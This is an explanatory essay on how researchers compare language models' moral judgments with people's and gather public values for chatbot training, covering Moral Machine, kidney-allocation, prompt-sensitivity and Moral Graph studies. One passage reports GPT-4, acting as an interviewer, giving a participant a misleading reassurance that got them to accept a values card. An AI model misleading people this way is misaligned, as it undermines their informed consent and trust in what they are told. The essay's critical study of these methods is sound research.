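A model ten times larger is about 21 percent closer to people, and halving the distance would take a model roughly 1,000 times larger. Size accounts for only about half of the variation between models. Extended reasoning also brought models, especially small ones, closer to people. In the kidney follow-up, however, it moved their choices slightly further away, if anything.

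Matching the Moral Machine's averages more closely doesn't always make a model better. Visitors to the website favoured people of higher status, but most people reject that preference when they can choose equal treatment. A model that ignored status would still score worse. The averages also don't show how a model decides single cases. A model could match the human preference for the young on average while giving the same answer to any particular dilemma every time. In practice, models tend to have stronger preferences than people do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto in which models showed almost absolute preferences where people's were graded.

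Models can behave quite differently when they don't have to decide. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models could hand over the decision in Moral Machine dilemmas, and did so in 68 to 100 percent of cases. They may treat this option so differently from a coin flip because a coin flip still decides who dies.

### The same dilemma in other words

If a model has moral priorities, they shouldn't depend on irrelevant details of the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this on four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum.

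| Change to the question | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (asking again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view, such as "I" to "the main person" | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, placed in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again, but the point of view and the format of the question mattered a great deal. With no instructions to judge, the models blamed the narrator alone in only 9 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent in the standard format. The results without instructions are less certain because another model had to work out the verdicts from free-form replies. A company that tested its chatbot with multiple-choice questions could get a poor idea of what it tells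 users.

Some of these changes may be reasonable. In one story, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models began to blame him. His confidence might be evidence of how he had treated her. But moving the instructions changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though it added no information about the stories.

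The kidney results also depended on details of the setup. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked drinking above age when they could see their previous answers, and below it when they couldn't. Describing patient B before patient A changed Claude's preferred patient in 5 of the 14 questions, but didn't change any of Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices. At the default randomness setting, GPT-4o always chose a patient who had one drink a day over one who had two, but at both a lower and a higher setting, it always chose the heavier drinker. Changing the randomness alone shouldn't reverse the choice like this, so something else about the question may have differed between the runs.

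Newer models have the same problem. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, by showing them pairs of wrongs and asking which was worse. Each wrong violated a different principle, such as loyalty, fairness or not hurting people. The researchers looked for a ranking of the principles that fitted each model's answers. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 sets of questions. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with three of its six sets unaffected.

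Averaging the answers hid these differences. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much like most people's. But for three of those four, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The researchers used each model's immediate answer, and extended reasoning might have changed the results. However, reasoning models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the format changed.

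People are inconsistent too, and even philosophers' judgments depend on the order in which they see the examples. But these shifts vary from person to person, while a popular model can give millions of users the same skewed answer because of how a developer arranged its instructions.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding context to a dilemma, such as a personal relationship, shifted the judgments of most of 22 models, but the details that influenced models most differed from those that influenced people most. A model that agreed with people about the basic story didn't necessarily agree with them once the details changed.

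### The majority, the spread, or neither?

A model that always follows the majority treats identical patients alike and works well where nearly everyone agrees, but it gives the minority no influence where people are divided. The majority can also be wrong, and it isn't clear that a model should copy people's indifference to whether a patient could have known the risks.

The alternative is to match the spread of opinion, so that a model gives each answer about as often as people do. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to align models with a distribution of human values. For a program that makes many decisions, this approach has the same merits and faults as Freedman's random draws for kidneys, which gave both minority views and prejudices a share of the decisions.

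Giving different people different verdicts makes less sense for advice. Someone who asks whether it was wrong not to pay for a brother's degree gets only one verdict, and isn't helped by the fact that the next person might get the opposite one. They would learn more from an answer explaining that people disagree and why. Dickerson and colleagues similarly advise that decision support tools present several plausible recommendations and how often each comes up.

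A model can also match the spread of human answers without understanding anything. On a dilemma that divides people between 50–50 and 60–40, flipping a coin would come within 10 points of the human split, apart from sampling error, and so would beat every model Russo and colleagues tested. Matching the majority's verdict doesn't prove understanding either. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people and models on 500 moral judgments and found that they often reached the same verdict for different reasons.

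Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, argue that most tests measure only whether a model's answers resemble people's. They want researchers to also test whether a model can pick out the morally relevant features of a case, find a principle that applies, and derive a verdict from it. These abilities are separate from matching people's answers. A model might predict that most people would give a kidney to the younger patient, yet fail to notice that a principle of saving the most years of life would also favour a healthy patient over a sick one of the same age.

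A test like this can show that a model applies a moral theory correctly, but not that the theory is right. Kierans and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet built a shared set of expert-checked answers showing what each theory implies. Without one, two tests of the same theory can give the same model different scores.

For some decisions, a model may not need moral views of its own. *CORDA* (2026) tests whether models can follow an explicit order of priorities when principles conflict. Such a model would suit organ allocation, where a public body already sets the priorities and is accountable for them. If the rules put age first, a model that gave more weight to a patient's drinking would be making a mistake, regardless of what most people think.

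## Chatbots: collecting values instead of choices

A parent asks a chatbot how to get a 10-year-old son to do his homework instead of spending all his time at the computer. One answer could recommend firm rules and a fixed routine, and another could suggest finding out what interests the boy. Language models pick up some priorities that nobody taught them, but developers also shape the models' priorities deliberately, commonly by asking people which of two such answers is better. The developers use these choices to train a second model that scores answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

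Like Nina's choice between kidney patients, the choice of the second answer doesn't show the person's reason. The person may value curiosity above discipline, doubt that rules would work on this boy, or like the friendlier tone. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

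### The case against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues identify four assumptions behind this practice and reject all of them.

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| People roughly act to satisfy their preferences, and a single score can represent these | Some values have no common measure, so a person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good |
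| A rational agent maximises the expected value of that score | This covers how to pursue preferences consistently, but not whether they are acceptable |
| A machine that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change over time, depend on the situation and can include harming others |
| A machine that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | People who don't notice an insult can outvote the people it targets |

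One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy and facing a severe risk of poverty, or moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A chatbot that scored each option would recommend one of them, even if the person asking preferred neither.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another and leaves out the reason. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a machine that has learned only the rankings may apply them wrongly to a new case. For example, someone might choose the answer about curiosity because rules wouldn't work on this boy, but want strict rules for his sister.

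They also think developers misdescribe their own method. The people who compare answers usually judge which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would like for themselves. These judgments can differ: most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories and still think it shouldn't. On this view, people's choices are evidence about the standard of conduct that the chatbot should follow.

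The right standard depends on the machine's role. A good assistant, they suggest, admits uncertainty about what a person wants, helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, puts the person's values before a passing request, and refuses to harm others. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives a medical example. Nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and doctors on diagnosis and treatment. A machine that pooled their preferences could miss what each role requires.

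Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a machine to negotiate its standards. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that negotiators with bad values may agree on bad standards. It proposes a minimum standard that no negotiation can override, but whoever sets that minimum may also have bad values.

A defender of preferences can accept most of these criticisms and still keep preferences as the target, as long as those preferences are informed and carefully considered. The parent wants the homework done tonight but, on reflection, might care more about whether the boy will still want to learn at 15. People who negotiate a standard are also expressing preferences, but about rules rather than answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that better information doesn't settle what to do when people's values change.

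The economist John Harsanyi provided a more technical defence. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the machine's, satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the machine's score for an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the individual scores:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

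Anyone who doesn't want a machine to add up preferences therefore has to reject one of the conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the axiom that a rational person can rank every pair of options. The choice between poverty and political freedom calls that axiom into question. The theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's preferences should get. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by imagining a choice behind a veil of ignorance.

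Both sides need to ask people questions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use preferences as evidence of people's values. The two sides disagree about what to do when that evidence is poor.

### From an interview to an arrow

Flanigan and Si proposed asking people for their priorities directly but haven't yet tried it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried a related method, which they call Moral Graph Elicitation, on 500 Americans. OpenAI funded the work.

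They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing. Someone looking for a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the quiet counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes, while the opening hours are a practical matter.

For the homework question, the method works like this:

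1. A participant tells GPT-4, acting as interviewer, what ChatGPT should consider when it answers the parent. Say the participant thinks the boy needs discipline.
2. GPT-4 asks about the participant's own life, for example when they acted on this value, whom they admire for it, and what they paid attention to.
3. It summarises the answers on a "values card", which the participant can correct. The card "Inspiring Discipline" lists role models, strategies, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. Another card, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when somebody's eyes light up and chances to guide them towards their passions.
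4. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. The narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted, then talked to a friend about astronomy and happily spent hours reading about it.
5. Other participants say whether the narrator became wiser.
6. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from discipline to curiosity and label it with a context, "when motivation is an issue". Participants did agree on this one.

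The cards and arrows form the "moral graph". To train a chatbot with it, a developer would have a program recognise the context in a parent's message, find the highest-ranked card for that context, and reward answers that follow the card. If that card were "Igniting Curiosity", the answer about the boy's interests would score higher than the one about routines. Klingefjord and colleagues left this training to later work, but they prompted GPT-4 to use the cards in a sample conversation.

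The ranking uses PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages. In a simplified, invented example, people judge discipline wiser than obedience, discipline wiser than routine, and curiosity wiser than discipline. Each judgment is drawn as an arrow pointing to the wiser value. Every value starts with one point and passes its total along its arrow. Discipline ends up with three points and curiosity with four, so curiosity ranks first, even though two arrows point to discipline and only one to curiosity. Using this method means assuming that curiosity is also wiser than obedience and routine, although nobody was asked to make those comparisons.

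### What 500 Americans thought of it

The participants matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues judge the result by six criteria for anything developers use to steer a model.

| Criterion | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse the values | 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph |
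| Robust | Outsiders can't easily sway the result | People who began with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else |
| Fine-grained | The values give clear guidance in a particular situation | Every arrow has a context, and every card lists what to pay attention to |
| Generalisable | The values carry over to new situations | Participants chose cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%) |
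| Auditable | People can see which values shaped an answer and where they came from | Anyone can trace a winning value back to what participants said |
| Scalable | More participants produce wiser values | "Informed Autonomy", a value common among people with experience of the abortion question, rose in the ranking as votes came in |

Some of this evidence is weak. If a card written about abortion suits a question about homework equally well, the values may generalise, or the cards may be too vague to be informative about either. The evidence on scale comes from one value and one question. The robustness result applies to sincere people who repeat a slogan, not to people who try to manipulate the graph.

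Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Moral Graph Elicitation did better on all the questions about legitimacy that the researchers considered relevant. But people may simply enjoy spending a quarter of an hour talking about themselves more than voting on strangers' comments. None of the participants had used a chatbot trained on the graph, and the researchers' own organisation expects satisfaction to fall once such a chatbot does things that some of them dislike.

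That warning comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, which also reports on political differences. Republicans and Democrats described slightly different values but often agreed that a third was wiser than either. Disagreement about direction led the researchers to drop only two of the 71 possible arrows that had enough votes. The two groups still disagreed about abortion itself, but they agreed on how a chatbot should talk to somebody considering one. That question is easier, but its answer is the guidance a chatbot needs.

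### Whose words are on the card?

A published transcript shows how much an interview can change a participant's answer. Asked how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, the participant wanted it to tell her not to do it because it would be murder. After several questions about the participant's life, GPT-4 produced a "Religious Adherence" card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists in a false religion. GPT-4 replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. The participant then accepted it, but "only with fellow Christians".

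The card in the transcript doesn't include that condition. GPT-4's reassurance was also misleading, since the project's aim was a single model that would work for everybody. In the finished graph, the claim that abortion is murder had disappeared, and the winning value in this area was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and their own conscience.

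Klingefjord and colleagues consider this a success because they want to find the values people live by behind the slogans they repeat. That may work for somebody who repeats a slogan without much thought, but this participant may have meant exactly what they wrote, and the status of the fetus is a large part of what people disagree about. If the method leaves out that belief as ideology, some of the agreement it finds comes from how it defines a value.

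The finding that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented doesn't rule this out, because people can approve of a well-written card that they would never have written themselves. When a new card closely resembled an existing one, participants saw the existing card, and 95 percent said it represented them well. The chatbot interviewer may also have influenced participants, since Teng and colleagues found that chatbots can shift people's moral judgments. Researchers could check for this by having different models or human interviewers question similar groups, then comparing the cards.

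### What "wiser" can hide

Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what the other was really about, or balance it against something else that matters. On this account, curiosity is wiser than discipline because both are ways to pursue achievement and curiosity works better. Participants found neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other, so the graph has no arrow between them.

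A parent might reply that curiosity is valuable but doesn't replace discipline, which is for the things that will never interest a child, such as brushing teeth or learning irregular verbs. The story about astronomy excludes that view, because the narrator discovers that discipline was unnecessary. One could just as easily write about someone who followed every new interest, finished nothing, and then learned the value of a routine.

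Klingefjord and colleagues wrote their instructions so that each story would look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A simple test would be to show half the participants the story in reverse. If most of them also thought the narrator had become wiser, the arrow would reflect how the story was written more than the values in it.

Participants also interpreted "wiser" in their own ways. Some may have judged that curiosity includes everything good about discipline, and others may just have preferred curiosity. A majority is enough to draw an arrow, so the ranking barely reflects the people who said no. When a dispute is obvious, because no value satisfies both sides or the arrows form a circle, Klingefjord and colleagues leave the question open and suggest separate models or an ordinary vote.

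### Half of people ask for the truth

An open question can be asked without an interviewer, but it gives people little help in working out what they think. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from the earlier PRISM survey, which asked people in 75 countries to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. The respondents were all English-speaking online workers, and the average answer was 40 words long.

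Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, followed by helpfulness and friendliness at 23 percent. But people meant different things by truth. Some wanted all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves. Others wanted reliable sources, expert consensus or peer-reviewed science, and some wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect.

These wishes don't always conflict, since a chatbot can cite its sources, admit uncertainty and describe a minority view in the same answer. They conflict when someone rejects what the experts agree on, as did the PRISM participant who considered accurate answers about COVID vaccines propaganda. We can't tell from the study how many people hold each view of truth, because most of those who asked for truth just used words like "factual" or "accurate".

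People disagreed more openly about other features:

| Feature | People who mentioned it | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving like a human | 229 | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Limits on what the AI will say | 162 | 106 | 18 | 38 |

Most of the 1,500 people mentioned neither feature, but they may still have had opinions about them, because they wrote down what came to mind first. Classifying the answers also took judgment, and two people who classified them independently agreed only moderately.

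Many answers contained conditions that a choice between two responses can't express, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested". Choices can also conflict with what people say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the survey participants' conversations with chatbots and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained errors. In two cases, the user had preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are weak evidence, but a chatbot trained on such choices would learn to make mistakes that sound good.

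Knowing which values people want in a chatbot still doesn't show how they would trade one against another. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate, so someone who asks for both warmth and accuracy hasn't said which matters more. They recommend telling people about such conflicts and then asking which value should take priority, much as the welfare studies did with speed and errors.

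### What developers did with public input

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public how their chatbots should behave. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an attempt to base such a list on public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise about the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models.

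| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | About 1,000 Americans | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States |
| Their task | Suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on other people's suggestions | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain the rankings |
| What changed | An experimental model, and later one principle in Claude's constitution | Some of the wording and rules in the Model Spec |
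| Who decided | Researchers turned the suggestions into principles, and Anthropic chose what to adopt | OpenAI, through internal review |

Anthropic's experimental model showed less social bias than a comparison model and was about as capable. The principle Anthropic later adopted for Claude concerned respect for disability rights. But voting on short statements tends to favour ones that nearly everyone can accept. Klingefjord and colleagues list some of the results, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", neither of which helps a model choose between honesty and kindness.

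In OpenAI's exercise, people ranked answers in concrete cases. The company then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. People hadn't read the Spec, so this doesn't show that they endorse 80 percent of its rules. OpenAI had also trained the reasoning model on data about human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. Disagreements were concentrated in political, sexual and graphic content, and in criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

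Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a brief news summary, reports changes to the guidelines on political content. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it was less willing to change its most basic rules.

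OpenAI had reasons to keep the final decision. Someone who ranks four answers to a single prompt isn't thinking about what would happen if the same rule let millions of people produce political propaganda. Even with written explanations, the exercise mostly collected choices rather than values. The company acknowledges that participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another, for example by approving of erotica without considering children's safety.

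OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a continuing investment. But OpenAI conducted its review internally, without the federal oversight and usual public consultation that apply to the American transplant network. Li points out that opening such decisions to more people would bring its own problem, because communities differ in how well equipped they are to organise a discussion and make their values heard.
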